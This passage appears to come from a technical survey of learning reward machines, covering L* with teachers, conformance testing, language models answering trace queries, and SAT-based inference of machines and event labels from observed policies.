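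Outside the environment there is no such correction, and the learned machine will tend to lack the preconditions that the environment enforced. A machine needs extra nodes to record whether the agent has met a precondition. If the environment guarantees the precondition, those nodes make no difference to any attainable reward, and a learner biased toward small machines will remove them whenever it can. For example, when a corridor always leads past the depot, the parcel looks irrelevant, and the same would happen to a safety check if the training site never let the agent skip it.

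Marking the moves that the data never tested, and distrusting the machine when it uses one, does not catch this for the one-node machine. That machine has three moves, for h, p and d, and the first episode tests all three. The untested combination is d straight after h, which the machine has no node to separate from d after p. To notice a new sequence, the observer also has to keep a record of the attainable ones. An automaton for that record needs four nodes, for the start, the hall, the depot and the end of the episode, which is one more than the delivery machine has.

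A learner could instead assume that anything it has never seen has reward 0. Once the door opens, this is right if the contract requires a visit to the depot, but wrong if it pays for any arrival at the delivery point, because the courier will then keep walking past the depot unnecessarily. The traces from the corridor are the same under both contracts, so they give no reason to prefer either default. The choice has to depend on something else, such as which mistake would do more harm. Assigning 0 to unfamiliar routes seems clearly safer for an agent near lava, while a courier who takes a slightly longer walk loses little.

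If the agent keeps receiving the true rewards after the door opens, the problem is temporary. The first trip through the door yields the trace h d with rewards 0 and 0, which contradicts the one-node machine. One of the smallest machines that now fit both routes has two nodes and records whether the courier has visited the depot. It still has no node for a completed delivery, because episodes end at d and no trace includes the reward for a second delivery. In this way, each change to the building can restore the conditions that it allows the agent to violate, but only after at least one violation.

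The observer will never see such a trace if the learned machine has replaced the original source of rewards, for instance when an engineer uses it to train new agents in a simulator. The machine would give a reward of 1 for the empty-handed arrival, the agent would learn to use the door, and every reward would match the hypothesis. The preference for small machines is harmless and saves data as long as the environment doesn't change. Before reusing the machine elsewhere, the observer needs evidence from outside the corridor. A simulator that can start an episode at the delivery point would provide it, as would the person who wrote the contract, by stating the reward for d when the courier has no parcel.

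## Asking a teacher about event sequences

A learner that can ask a teacher about event sequences doesn't have to wait for an informative trace. In the courier example, the teacher could be the person who wrote the contract, who could answer many questions besides the one about arriving empty-handed. If the teacher will also check a completed reward automaton, the learner can know when to stop.

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed that two kinds of question are enough to identify any finite automaton exactly. For reward machines they are:

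- a trace question, in which the learner names an event sequence and the teacher states the reward on its last event;
- an equivalence question, in which the learner proposes a whole machine. The teacher either confirms that it is input-output equivalent to the true one or returns a counterexample, a trace on which the two machines differ, with the correct rewards.

In Angluin's original version, the learner asks whether a sequence belongs to a set, and the teacher answers yes or no. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) uses the version for machines with outputs and calls the questions about traces "output queries".

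### L* on the delivery machine

Angluin's algorithm, L*, fills in a table of histories and continuations like the one for characteristic samples. The learner keeps some of the histories as candidate nodes, and the other rows are their one-event extensions. Before proposing a machine, it checks that the table is

- closed, meaning that every extension has the same row as some kept history. If one doesn't, the learner keeps that extension too;
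- consistent, meaning that kept histories with equal rows still have equal rows after any one further event. If two don't, the learner adds a column made of that event and the continuation on which they then differ.

In the delivery task, the learner starts by keeping the empty history ε, with columns d and p. Six trace questions fill the table.

| History | d | p |
|---|---|---|
| ε (kept) | 0 | 0 |
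| d | 0 | 0 |
| p | 1 | 0 |

No kept history has the same row as p, so the learner keeps p and asks four more questions about its extensions.

| History | d | p |
|---|---|---|
| ε (kept) | 0 | 0 |
| p (kept) | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 |
| p d | 0 | 0 |
| p p | 1 | 0 |

The table is now closed and consistent. It has two distinct rows and defines the familiar incorrect machine that rewards every round of pickup and delivery. The learner proposes this machine, and the teacher returns the counterexample p d p d with rewards 0, 1, 0 and 0.

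L* keeps every prefix of the counterexample, which takes eleven more trace questions. The rows for ε and p d are equal, but appending p to each gives rows that differ, because d then yields a reward of 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The learner therefore adds the column p d, which requires six more questions.

| History | d | p | p d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (kept) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p (kept) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
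| p d (kept) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p d p (kept) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p d p d (kept) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p p | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p d d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p d p p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p d p d d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p d p d p | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three distinct rows give the delivery machine, and the teacher confirms it. The learner has asked 27 trace questions and two equivalence questions.

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later found a way to use a counterexample that takes fewer trace questions. The learner adds only the new column, then finds the missing row when it checks for closure. Learning the delivery machine this way takes 17 trace questions and the same two equivalence questions. Together with the reward for p d p d, the answers are exactly the 18 rewards in the eight-trace characteristic sample. Building that sample required knowing the machine in advance, but the learner obtains the same rewards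 by asking questions.

As with characteristic samples, a true machine with n nodes never produces more than n distinct rows. The proposed machine is the only one of its size or smaller that fits the table. A counterexample rules out that machine, so the next proposal must be larger, and the learner needs at most n equivalence questions. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) notes that the running time is polynomial in the size of the minimal automaton and the total length of the counterexamples, so a teacher who picks long counterexamples slows the learner down.

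### What a "yes" is worth

After ten trace questions, the two-node machine was consistent with every answer. Even after 27 questions, a contract that renews four events after a rewarded delivery would fit every answer, because it first differs from the delivery machine on the eighth event and no question was longer than seven events. The teacher's "yes" rules out every such alternative because it covers infinitely many traces.

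Equivalence questions can also spare the learner a long search. In the task that rewards only one secret sequence of ten events, the learner can propose the machine that never gives reward, and the teacher must then return a trace containing that sequence.

### Replacing the "yes" with tests

Often nobody can confirm a whole machine, but the learner can still test its proposal. The standard construction is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed in the 1970s. It takes a minimal proposed machine with n nodes and an upper limit N on the nodes of the true one. Each test joins three parts:

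1. an access trace of the proposed machine, or a one-event extension of one;
2. any sequence of at most N − n further events;
3. a continuation from a set W that separates every two nodes of the proposed machine.

If every test gives the predicted rewards, the two machines are equivalent. The true machine responds to W differently after each of the n access traces, so W sorts its nodes into at least n groups. By the group-splitting argument for complete data, allowing one more event in front of W either splits a group or shows that no group will ever split again. At most N − n splits remain, so the last two parts of the tests separate any two inequivalent nodes of the true machine. The tests therefore show which access trace leads to the same node as each extension, which determines every move.

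When N = n, the middle part is empty and the tests for the delivery machine are the eight traces of the characteristic sample. Once we remove duplicates and prefixes, there are 2ᴺ traces, so the number doubles with each extra node the observer allows for. It is 16 for N = 4, 1,024 for N = 10 and about a million for N = 20. The number grows faster when there are more events. For a ten-node machine with five events, the earlier bound gives 459 tests for N = 10, and allowing for three more nodes raises this to 71,604.

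No choice of tests can avoid this growth. Suppose the true machine also gives a bonus when one particular sequence of N − 3 events immediately follows the first delivery. Such a machine has N nodes. Each trace contains at most one first delivery, so it can test at most one of the 2ᴺ⁻³ possible sequences. Confirming the delivery machine with certainty therefore takes at least 2ᴺ⁻³ traces. Without a limit N on the number of nodes, no finite number of traces is enough.

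Many learners rely on random tests. A machine that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of the traces from some distribution has a less than 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests drawn from it. However, this bound does not rule out errors on rare traces. In the task with the ten-event secret, the machine that never gives a reward is wrong on only one in 1,024 random ten-event traces, so it would pass 300 such tests about three times in four. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) reports this kind of failure with a randomised W-method, which sometimes missed a counterexample and let the learner accept a model that was too small.

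### Questions that no run can answer

In the corridor, with events h, p and d, L* begins with twelve trace questions. A courier can act out only two of them, h and h p. The other ten concern sequences that can't happen in the building, such as a delivery before any other event. Only someone who knows the contract, or a model standing in for that person, can answer them. These ten are also the questions most worth asking a person, since a single answer, that d earns a reward of 0 in h d, rules out the one-node machine.

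A learner can instead treat "don't know" as a third answer and leave the cell blank. Rows with blanks can be compatible without being equal, as histories were in the restricted environment, so the learner can no longer identify the nodes directly from the table. It has to search for a smallest machine that agrees with all the known answers, and the equivalence question becomes whether the proposed machine agrees with everything the teacher knows.

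If the teacher knows everything about some set of traces and checks each proposed machine against all of them, the learner ends with a smallest machine that is correct on that set. There may be several such machines, as in the example with x, y, z and t. If the set is exactly the attainable traces, the learned machine is guaranteed to be equivalent to the true one on them.

An incomplete teacher, which leaves some traces unanswered, is useful when those traces don't matter. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* describes a bug in an online store. An automaton that accepts exactly the inputs that cause the crash needs 20 nodes, because it must also track logins and logouts. With an incomplete teacher, the learner finds a more concise description of the same bug. When the goal is to learn a contract, however, the learner may miss a precondition if traces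 are left unanswered.

### A demonstrator as the teacher

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses L* to help learn rewards from demonstrations. For each trace question, a demonstrator tries to carry out a sequence of subgoals, and the environment returns success or failure. If the sequence succeeds, the demonstrator adds several demonstrations of it to the data. The system records any sequence that is impossible to carry out as a failure.

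In the corridor, this rule would lead to a four-node reward machine that gives a reward only for the exact sequence h p d. The learner would be treating a limit of the building, that the courier can't wait at the depot, as a term of the contract. If the building later let the courier wait there, the machine would give 0 for h p p d, although the contract pays 1.

The system answers the equivalence question indirectly. It learns a neural-network reward function over pairs of environment state and automaton node, then computes a policy and estimates how often that policy completes the task. If the success rate reaches a threshold, the system accepts the automaton. Otherwise it runs simulations until it finds a sequence on which the automaton and the task differ.

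Memarian and colleagues tested this on three navigation tasks for a simulated aerial vehicle. In every task, the system found an automaton equivalent to the true one within three rounds. In the hardest task, the vehicle had to visit regions of buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, and any other order meant permanent failure. With the learned rewards, the vehicle succeeded 96 per cent of the time on average across ten new environments. A baseline that recorded only which types of region had been visited succeeded 11 per cent of the time, because it couldn't represent the second visit to the buildings. On the easiest task the rates were close, at 95 and 93 per cent.

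The threshold is a weak substitute for an equivalence question because it tests the policy, not the automaton. One intermediate automaton in the hardest task accepted the right sequence but also allowed the vehicle to start again after a mistake. A policy that never made a mistake would have passed the threshold with this automaton and left its error uncorrected.

### Language models as teachers

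A large language model can use a written description of the task to answer questions about traces, even traces that the environment can't produce. In *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" about the grid task with lava, water and drying tiles. Without the "unsure" option, it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then answered "yes" or "no" anyway.

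L* cannot use the answer "unsure", so the experiments recorded it as "no". A second learner looks for two smallest automata that fit all the answers so far and asks about a sequence on which they differ. If the model answers "unsure", the learner asks another question. This learner did as well as L* or better in every condition, and both improved when the model could answer "unsure". Even when the prompt contained all the written rules, the system still needed 5 to 15 rounds of inference from two demonstrations to learn a good automaton.

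The best evidence on error rates comes from two papers by Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning* (2024) and its follow-up, *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (2026). The follow-up introduces CAPAL, a version of L* that tolerates wrong answers. GPT-4o was the teacher, but an error-free program answered the equivalence questions.

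| How the model answers | Wrong answers | Automata that L* learned exactly | Automata that CAPAL learned exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no at once | 15.6% | 7% | 25% |
| Reasoning first | 6.8% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasoning, then a check of the reasoning | 4.4% | 43% | 68% |
| Reasoning, with contrasting examples | 4.7% | 54% | 82% |
| Writing a program that answers every question | 1.3% | 68% | 93% |

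Each of the first four error rates is based on 1,040 to 1,390 questions, and the rates are the same in both papers. The 2026 paper describes a collection of 200 automata, but every share in the last two columns is a multiple of 1/28, up to rounding, and the 2024 paper used 28 textbook exercises. The shares are therefore probably less precise than they would be with a sample of 200. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

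Even a small error rate makes L* much less reliable because it treats every answer as correct. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 27 answers right for the delivery machine would be about 1 per cent at the highest error rate in the table, 27 per cent at an error rate of 4.7 per cent, and 70 per cent at the lowest rate.

Asking the same question again doesn't necessarily correct a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times about each of a set of binary strings, and for several strings it was wrong more than half the time. A majority vote over many repetitions would give the wrong answer for those strings. CAPAL instead compares two histories on many continuations. If each answer is wrong with probability η, the answers for two equivalent histories will differ on a fraction of about 2η(1 − η) of the continuations, or 18 per cent for η = 0.1. The learner separates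 the histories only if their answers differ clearly more often than that. Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL finds the right automaton with high probability, provided η is below one half and every equivalence question gets a correct answer.

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) shows how well that proviso holds in a working system. GPT-5.5 answers trace questions about tasks in the game Minecraft, and running the learned automaton in the game replaces the equivalence question. Learning stops when a run succeeds without a counterexample within a fixed budget. To test this replacement, the researchers damaged correct automata and checked whether runs exposed the fault. The runs exposed it 94 per cent of the time on average, but only 49 per cent for tasks involving emerald ore.

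The learner can succeed despite such misses. In a separate experiment with CAPAL, a simulated teacher missed existing counterexamples up to 10 per cent of the time, and the learner still found the right automaton, usually in 80 to 95 per cent of runs. Those misses were independent, so asking again could catch an error. But a counterexample that the environment can't produce is missed every time. If a language model wrongly answered that h d gives a reward of 1 in the corridor, no run there would reveal the error, and the learner needs the model for this kind of question.

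For rules such as "sleep at night", CEDAR also relies on people to supply counterexamples. They gave eight counterexamples for that rule, five for mining only at night and four for staying in a particular forest. The automaton for "sleep at night" has nine nodes. A person can also supply a counterexample for a trace that the environment rules out, but has to think of it first.

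## Only the agent's policy is seen, not its rewards

Every observer so far has received a reward, a success label or a teacher's answer for a trace. Suppose now that the observer sees only what the courier does. She tends to head for the depot when she has no parcel and for the door when she has one, and she wanders after the delivery. The observer has to work out from this behavior alone what her contract requires her to remember.

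Shehab and colleagues give a method for this case. Their observer knows the environment, including its events and transition probabilities, as well as γ, λ and an upper limit N on the number of nodes. The courier follows the softmax policy π(a | s, u), which depends on her node u. Her behaviour reveals only the prefix tree policy, which lists the same probabilities by event history:

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(σ)).

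Here σ is any attainable history and s is any state in which it can end. Knowing the policy to depth l means knowing these probabilities for all histories of at most l events. Policy-equivalent machines give the same probabilities at every depth.

### Different behaviour means different nodes

If the agent's action probabilities in the same state s differ after two histories σ and σ′, the histories lead to different nodes. If both led to the same node u, the formula above would give π(a | s, u) after each, so the probabilities would be equal. Shehab and colleagues call two histories that differ in this way a negative example, but this report uses the term "negative pair".

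Arranged by history instead of node, the delivery task's probabilities at γ = 0.9 and λ = 1 are:

| History | Place | Probability of heading for the depot |
|---|---|---|
| d, or d d | door | 0.54 |
| p d | door | 0.50 |
| p | depot | 0.46 |
| p d p | depot | 0.50 |

The histories d and p d form a negative pair at the door, and p and p d p form one at the depot. The observer can't compare u0 with u1 directly, because the courier is only ever at the door in u0 and at the depot in u1. But the observer can still separate them. If d and p led to the same node, then appending d to each would give two histories, d d and p d, that also lead to the same node. This is impossible because d d and p d are a negative pair.

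The converse of the rule is false. Two nodes can produce the same behaviour in every state and still pay different rewards.

### From negative pairs to a machine

The search for a machine starts with its nodes and moves and leaves the rewards for later. A machine without its rewards will be called a skeleton here. For a skeleton with n nodes, Shehab and colleagues introduce a Boolean variable b(i, e, j) for each possible move, which is true when event e leads from node i to node j. Node 1 is the start node. A SAT solver then looks for values that satisfy two kinds of constraint:

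- for each node i and event e, exactly one b(i, e, j) is true;
- for each negative pair, no node is the end point of both histories.

For the pair d and p d, the second constraint requires the two histories to end at different nodes. No node j can have b(1, d, j) true if b(1, p, i) and b(i, d, j) are both true for some node i. For histories of any length, let B_e be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is b(i, e, j), and let v be the column vector with a 1 for the start node and 0 elsewhere. After the history e₁ … e_m, the vector B_{e_m}ᵀ ⋯ B_{e₁}ᵀ v has a single 1, which marks the node reached. The constraint requires that the vectors of the two histories in a negative pair never have a 1 in the same place.

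As in joint inference, the number of nodes starts at one and rises until something fits. In the delivery task, this goes as follows, counting skeletons that differ only by renaming as one:

| Depth to which the observer knows the policy | Nodes in the smallest skeleton that fits | Number of such skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

At depth three, the solver already requires the third node, but the data don't yet determine where that node leads. Event d might leave the courier in u2 or take her to u1, and p might leave her in u2 or take her to u0. Traces of depth four determine both transitions. For the same machine, an observer with complete reward data needed traces of length five. The courier's behaviour reveals the machine in shorter traces because she plans ahead and changes her movements before she collects a reward.

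Once the solver has a skeleton, the algorithm copies the observed action probabilities onto its nodes. This is possible because any two histories that lead to the same node have the same action probabilities in every state they share; otherwise they would have formed a negative pair. Finally, the algorithm looks for rewards ρ(u, e) that make these probabilities optimal.

### A depth that is always enough

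Longer histories could keep adding negative pairs. However, Shehab and colleagues prove that if a skeleton with at most N nodes satisfies all the constraints up to depth |S|N², it also satisfies those at every greater depth. Here |S| is the number of environment states.

The proof runs the true machine and a candidate skeleton side by side in the environment. Each step gives a triple of the environment state, the true machine's node and the candidate's node, and there are at most |S|N² such triples.

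Suppose the candidate satisfies every constraint up to depth |S|N² but violates a later one. Then the candidate sends two histories σ and σ′ to the same node, although the agent acts differently after them in some state s*. Take a route through the environment that produces σ and ends in s*. If the route is longer than |S|N² steps, some triple of environment state, candidate node and true machine node occurs twice. We can cut everything after its first occurrence, up to and including its second. The shortened route is still possible because the environment is in the same state at both ends of the cut. It also ends at the same triple as before because both machines resume from the same nodes.

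Cutting every such cycle from σ leaves a history σ̄ of at most |S|N² events, and the same procedure shortens σ′ to σ̄′. The true machine reaches the same nodes after the shortened histories as after the originals, so the agent's behaviour in s* still differs between σ̄ and σ̄′. They are therefore a negative pair within the depth already covered. But the candidate also reaches the same nodes as before, so it sends σ̄ and σ̄′ to one node and violates a constraint it was assumed to satisfy. This contradiction proves the claim.

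The triple must include the environment state. Otherwise, cutting a history could join two environment states with no path between them, and the shorter history might be impossible to reach. There are n · m² triples, the same as the number of combinations that gave shorter episodes for joint inference.

No depth is enough without a limit on the number of nodes. For example, a contract could renew two events after each delivery but pay 0.45 instead of 1. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the lower pay exactly offsets the value of future deliveries, so the courier acts as she would under the original contract until the renewal, when she starts looking for parcels again. Longer delays have the same effect with pay closer to 1. An observer who doesn't see the pay can't rule out these contracts before they renew.

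### The depths that worked in practice

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. They computed the exact prefix tree policy for each, so the tests have no sampling error.

| Task | States | Node limit | Sufficient depth | Depth used | Negative pairs | Solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 |
| Rooms with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 |
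| Stacking blocks | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 |
| Stacking with a bad configuration | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 |

In the first task, a robot patrols rooms A, B, C and D in that order on a four-by-four grid, with a small chance of slipping into a neighbouring cell, and earns 1 for completing the order. The theorem asks for depth 256. With four events there could be up to 4²⁵⁶ histories of that length, a number with 155 digits, so nobody could write down the policy to that depth. At depth 6, exactly six skeletons with four nodes remained, and all six were renamings of the true one. (The start node has a fixed name, which leaves 3! = 6 ways to name the other three.)

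The second task puts a hallway between the rooms. The robot now has to produce A H B H C, rather than A B C, to reach the last node. The hallway grid has fewer states than the original, so the theorem's depth falls from 256 to 144, yet the observer needs longer histories. The theorem's depth is therefore a poor guide to which of two environments is easier to learn from. At depth 9 the method again recovered the true skeleton up to renaming.

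The third task has three coloured blocks and three piles. Each arrangement of the blocks is a state, and each action moves the top block of one pile to another. The robot has to build three particular arrangements, a, b and c, in that order, and all other arrangements emit a neutral event I. Two skeletons fitted at depth 9, differing only in the names of the two nodes after the start.

All four rows also use an assumption that Shehab and colleagues call non-stuttering: if an event leads into a node, repeating it doesn't lead out again. Under this assumption, many negative pairs impose the same constraint, and the solver needs only the shortest of them. On the four rooms, dropping the assumption raised the number of pairs to 168,341 and the solver time to 6.97 seconds. Shehab and colleagues report that the time to write the constraints grew much more than the solver time. They still recovered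 the true skeleton, so the answer's uniqueness there didn't depend on the assumption. To use the assumption, the observer has to know beforehand that it holds. It fails, for instance, if a contract requires two pickups in a row.

An observer can sometimes be certain before reaching the theorem's depth. When the solver uses N nodes, the true skeleton, padded with spare nodes if necessary, always fits the data. So, as Shehab and colleagues point out, the observer can stop if the N-node skeletons that fit are all policy-equivalent. This check has to use N nodes rather than the smallest number that fits, because at depth one in the delivery task, the only one-node skeleton that fits is wrong.

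### When success and failure look alike

In the fourth task, the robot has to build a and then b, and should avoid configuration d. If it succeeds, it moves to node u2 and earns 1 at every later step. If it passes through d first, it gets 0.2 immediately, moves to node u3 and earns nothing afterwards.

The robot can never leave node u2 or u3, and its actions there don't affect its reward, so it picks them uniformly at random in both. Someone who sees only the policy therefore can't distinguish the sequences a, I, b and a, I, d, b, although one is a success and the other a failure.

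Shehab and colleagues found more than 1,000 four-node skeletons that fit the policy at depth 8. They found only one with three nodes, up to renaming, and it merges u2 and u3.

Redundant nodes make the large number less alarming. If the events are a, b, d and I and the non-stuttering rule still applies, 1,026 four-node skeletons are just the three-node skeleton with a redundant fourth node. In some, no history ever reaches the extra node. In others, it duplicates an existing node, and the machine may move between the two copies in various ways. All 1,026 can produce the same policy as the three-node skeleton. The true skeleton is one of them, but the robot's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

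In this task, a reward of 1 at every step after the robot builds b is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 at the next step, or 9 when discounted back to the step when it builds b. The three-node machine can therefore give a reward of 9 for b, keep the 0.2 for d and give no reward in the merged node. This leaves the relative values of the robot's choices unchanged. The algorithm found quite different rewards, including 6.45 for every event in the merged node, because one skeleton usually admits many sets of rewards.

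The smaller machine ends in the same node whether the robot finishes the job or ruins it, so someone using it to check the robot's work could not tell which had happened. It can also mispredict the robot under a different discount factor. At discount γ, the payments after b are worth γ/(1 − γ) under the true contract, which is less than 0.2 whenever γ is below 1/6. At γ = 0.1, a robot that could reach either b or d in one move would therefore prefer d under the true contract. Under the three-node machine, the payment for b is still 9, so the machine predicts that the robot will choose b.

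An environment in which the robot could end the episode would also separate the two nodes. Ending it would cost the robot 1 per step after a success and no reward after a failure. (The entropy bonus would stop too, but it is worth the same in both nodes.)

### A skeleton may have no rewards

In the block task, the merged node could be given rewards that explain the policy because its two parts differed in value by the same amount in every state. In general, a skeleton can satisfy every negative pair at every depth even when no choice of rewards for it explains the policy.

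Suppose a courier starts at the north gate or the south gate with equal probability. From either gate she can go to the shop or the market, and the episode then ends. Each of the four places emits a different event. Her contract pays 1 if she reaches the shop from the north gate, and nothing otherwise. With λ = 1, she chooses the shop 73 per cent of the time from the north gate and 50 per cent from the south gate.

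There are no negative pairs here. The two gates are different states, so the rule never compares her behaviour at one with her behaviour at the other, and her actions after she leaves the gate have no consequences. The solver therefore accepts a one-node machine, however deep the data go. But a one-node machine must give the same reward for the shop whichever gate she came from, so she would choose the shop equally often from both, and no rewards could produce rates of 73 and 50 per cent. The true machine needs a second node to record which gate she came from.

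If rewards could depend freely on the state and the action, some reward would always explain the observed policy. One could pick any values V for the pairs of state and node, and set the reward for each action to λ log π(a | s, u) + V(s, u), minus γ times the expected value of V at the next pair. The softmax rule then returns exactly the observed policy. A reward machine's reward depends only on the node and the next event, so it may be unable to reproduce the policy.

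In the first version of the paper, the main theorem is that the algorithm returns a policy-equivalent machine if the depth is at least |S|N². The proof shows that any skeleton satisfying the constraints reproduces the observed policy when the probabilities are copied onto its nodes, and that constraints beyond the sufficient depth are redundant. It does not show that the last step, the search for rewards, has a solution. Shehab and colleagues treat that step as a standard inverse reinforcement learning problem. The theorem is therefore correct whenever the search succeeds, as it can in all four of their tasks, but it needs the extra assumption that suitable rewards exist.

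A small change to the algorithm would remove the gap. For a given skeleton, the rewards and values have to satisfy

λ log π(a | s, u) + V(s, u) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [ ρ(u, L(s′)) + γ V(s′, δ(u, L(s′))) ]

for every action and every pair of state and node that can occur. The probabilities on the left are known, so these are linear equations in V and ρ, and a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. If they don't, the solver should exclude that skeleton and look for another one, adding a node when it runs out of candidates. The true skeleton passes the check, so the search ends by the time it reaches the true machine's size. Every policy-equivalent machine passes as well, which means that the first skeleton to succeed at the sufficient depth has the fewest nodes possible. The cost is that the solver may have to reject many skeletons first. In the example with the gates, any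 two-node skeleton that sends both gates to the same node fails too.

These equations also contain information that is not in the negative pairs. In the two-place delivery environment, the courier's choice depends only on her node, for every machine. Her choice probabilities are 0.54 at the door after d and 0.46 at the depot after p, so these histories must lead to different nodes, even though they end in different states. An observer who uses this fact can identify the delivery skeleton at depth three instead of four.

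### Estimating the policy from demonstrations

In practice, an observer does not know the exact action probabilities. The first version of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* notes that a finite set of optimal trajectories can approximate them as closely as desired, but leaves the number of trajectories needed for later work. The journal version (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) extends the results to an observer who has only demonstrations from an optimal policy.

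The delivery task shows how much data this can take. At λ = 1, the observer has to distinguish a probability of 0.536 after d from one of 0.500 after p d. A standard comparison of two proportions needs about 4,100 visits to each history to do this with a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction. The skeleton can be identified at depth four, where a given history comes up in roughly one episode in sixteen, so the comparison takes some 66,000 episodes. At the theorem's depth for this task, 2 × 3² = 18, a given history comes up about once in 262,000 episodes, and the same comparison would take about a billion episodes.

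When the courier acts less randomly, each difference is easier to detect, but she produces fewer unusual histories, so the observer sees less of the machine. At λ = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.78 and 0.50, and around 60 visits to each history are enough to tell them apart. However, she begins with d d d d in about one episode in 190, compared with one in 20 at λ = 1.

Wrongly declaring a negative pair does more harm than missing a real one. The solver must then separate two histories that lead to the same node, which permanently excludes the true skeleton. A missed pair only leaves the solver with more candidates, which later data may remove. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 100,000 comparisons of histories that share a node would produce about 5,000 false pairs. The observer therefore needs a much stricter threshold than for a single test, and meeting it takes more demonstrations.

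The journal version also adds a robotic arm with a continuous state space and real data from experiments with mice. In an accompanying video, Shehab and colleagues show a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm stacking blocks with a machine that the method learned. In a continuous state space, exactly the same state rarely occurs after two different histories, so the observer has to decide which states are similar enough to compare.

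The mice are a harder test of the assumptions. For the grids and the blocks, Shehab and colleagues wrote the true reward machine and computed its optimal policy, so they could compare the result with the truth. There is no known reward machine for the mice, and a mouse need not follow a softmax policy with a fixed λ. If it grows tired or loses interest during a session, its behaviour in the same place will change even though the task has not. The method would treat that change as a negative pair and add a node for it. Varying the time of day and session length, while keeping the event history the same, would help distinguish fatigue from memory of the task.

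## The events are hidden, or events and rewards are misread

So far, the observer has known which event each state emits, such as "pick up" at the courier's depot and "deliver" at the door. Without this knowledge, an observer who sees the courier walk between rooms has to work out which rooms matter to her contract, as well as what the contract requires her to remember.

Shehab and colleagues study this case in their 2026 paper on raw state trajectories. Their observer has the same knowledge as before, except that the histories are sequences of states instead of events, so it must recover the map L from states to events as well as the machine.

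### Finding the map and the machine together

The method extends the SAT search for known events. It keeps the variables b(i, e, j) for the machine's moves and adds a variable for each pair of event e and state s, which is true when s emits e. Each state emits exactly one event. A negative pair now consists of two state histories, and a solution must still send them to different nodes. The sufficient depth is still |S|N². If the observer doesn't know how many events there are, allowing one per state is enough.

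The constraints depend on the map and the machine only through δ(u, L(s)), the node that follows u when the agent enters s. If two solutions agree on this node for every u and s, no history can distinguish them. The simplest example is swapping the names of two events in both the map and the machine. An observer who allows more events than necessary also can't tell whether two cells of a room emit the same event or two events that the machine treats alike. In the extreme case, every state has its own event, and the map carries no information.

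The solver can also merge events that should be separate. Suppose the courier can go from any place to any other, and a delivery earns a reward of 1 at the front door and 2 at the back door. Both deliveries lead to u2, so a map that gives the doors the same event satisfies every negative pair. But the machine would then have to give the same reward at both doors, which can't explain why the courier prefers the back door. As with known events, the observer has to check whether a solution admits suitable rewards.

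Shehab and colleagues tested the method on the four-room patrol task, now with the events hidden. Fixing the first cell's event leaves 4¹⁵ ways, about a billion, to assign four events to the sixteen cells. At depth 9, exactly 36 solutions remained, all of them the true machine and the true map under different names. The nodes can be renamed in six ways, as they could with known events, and the three events not fixed by the first cell can also be renamed in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 = 36. The method also recovered the map when the rooms had irregular, Tetris-like shapes.

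In a second task, a warehouse robot alternates between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Twelve solutions remained at depth 9, again differing only in names. The method gave the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone an event each, inferred from the robot's movements that the remaining cells don't matter, and assigned them all to a fourth event.

### Choosing which histories to compare

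At depth 9, the patrol task already has about 382,000 state histories and 414 million negative pairs. Shehab and colleagues gave the solver only a random sample of 5,000 pairs for each final state. They also developed an active method that avoids collecting most of the pairs in the first place:

1. Solve the problem at a shallow depth and draw a sample of the solutions as candidates.
2. For each sampled candidate, search at random for pairs of longer histories that end in the same state and, according to that candidate, at the same node.
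3. For each pair, count how many sampled candidates send the two histories to the same node and how many send them to different nodes. Rank the pairs by the smaller count, so that those that split the candidates most evenly come first.
4. Look up the agent's action probabilities for the top 250 pairs. Where they differ, add the pair as a constraint and solve again. Then increase the depth by one and repeat.

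Suppose about half the sampled candidates send two traces to the same node. If the agent acts differently after those traces, that rules out this half. If it acts the same, no candidates are ruled out, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour. A teacher who answers questions about rewards is more informative here, since either answer can rule out candidates.

On the patrol task, 1,152 solutions remained at depth 6, which is 32 different candidates if each appeared under all 36 of its names. With samples of 200 candidates, 96.6 per cent of 30 trials reached the true set of 36 solutions by depth 13, compared with 83.3 per cent with samples of 100. Random queries still left 378 solutions on average.

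| Patrol task | All histories | Active queries |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 9 | 13 |
| State histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative pairs | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Mean running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

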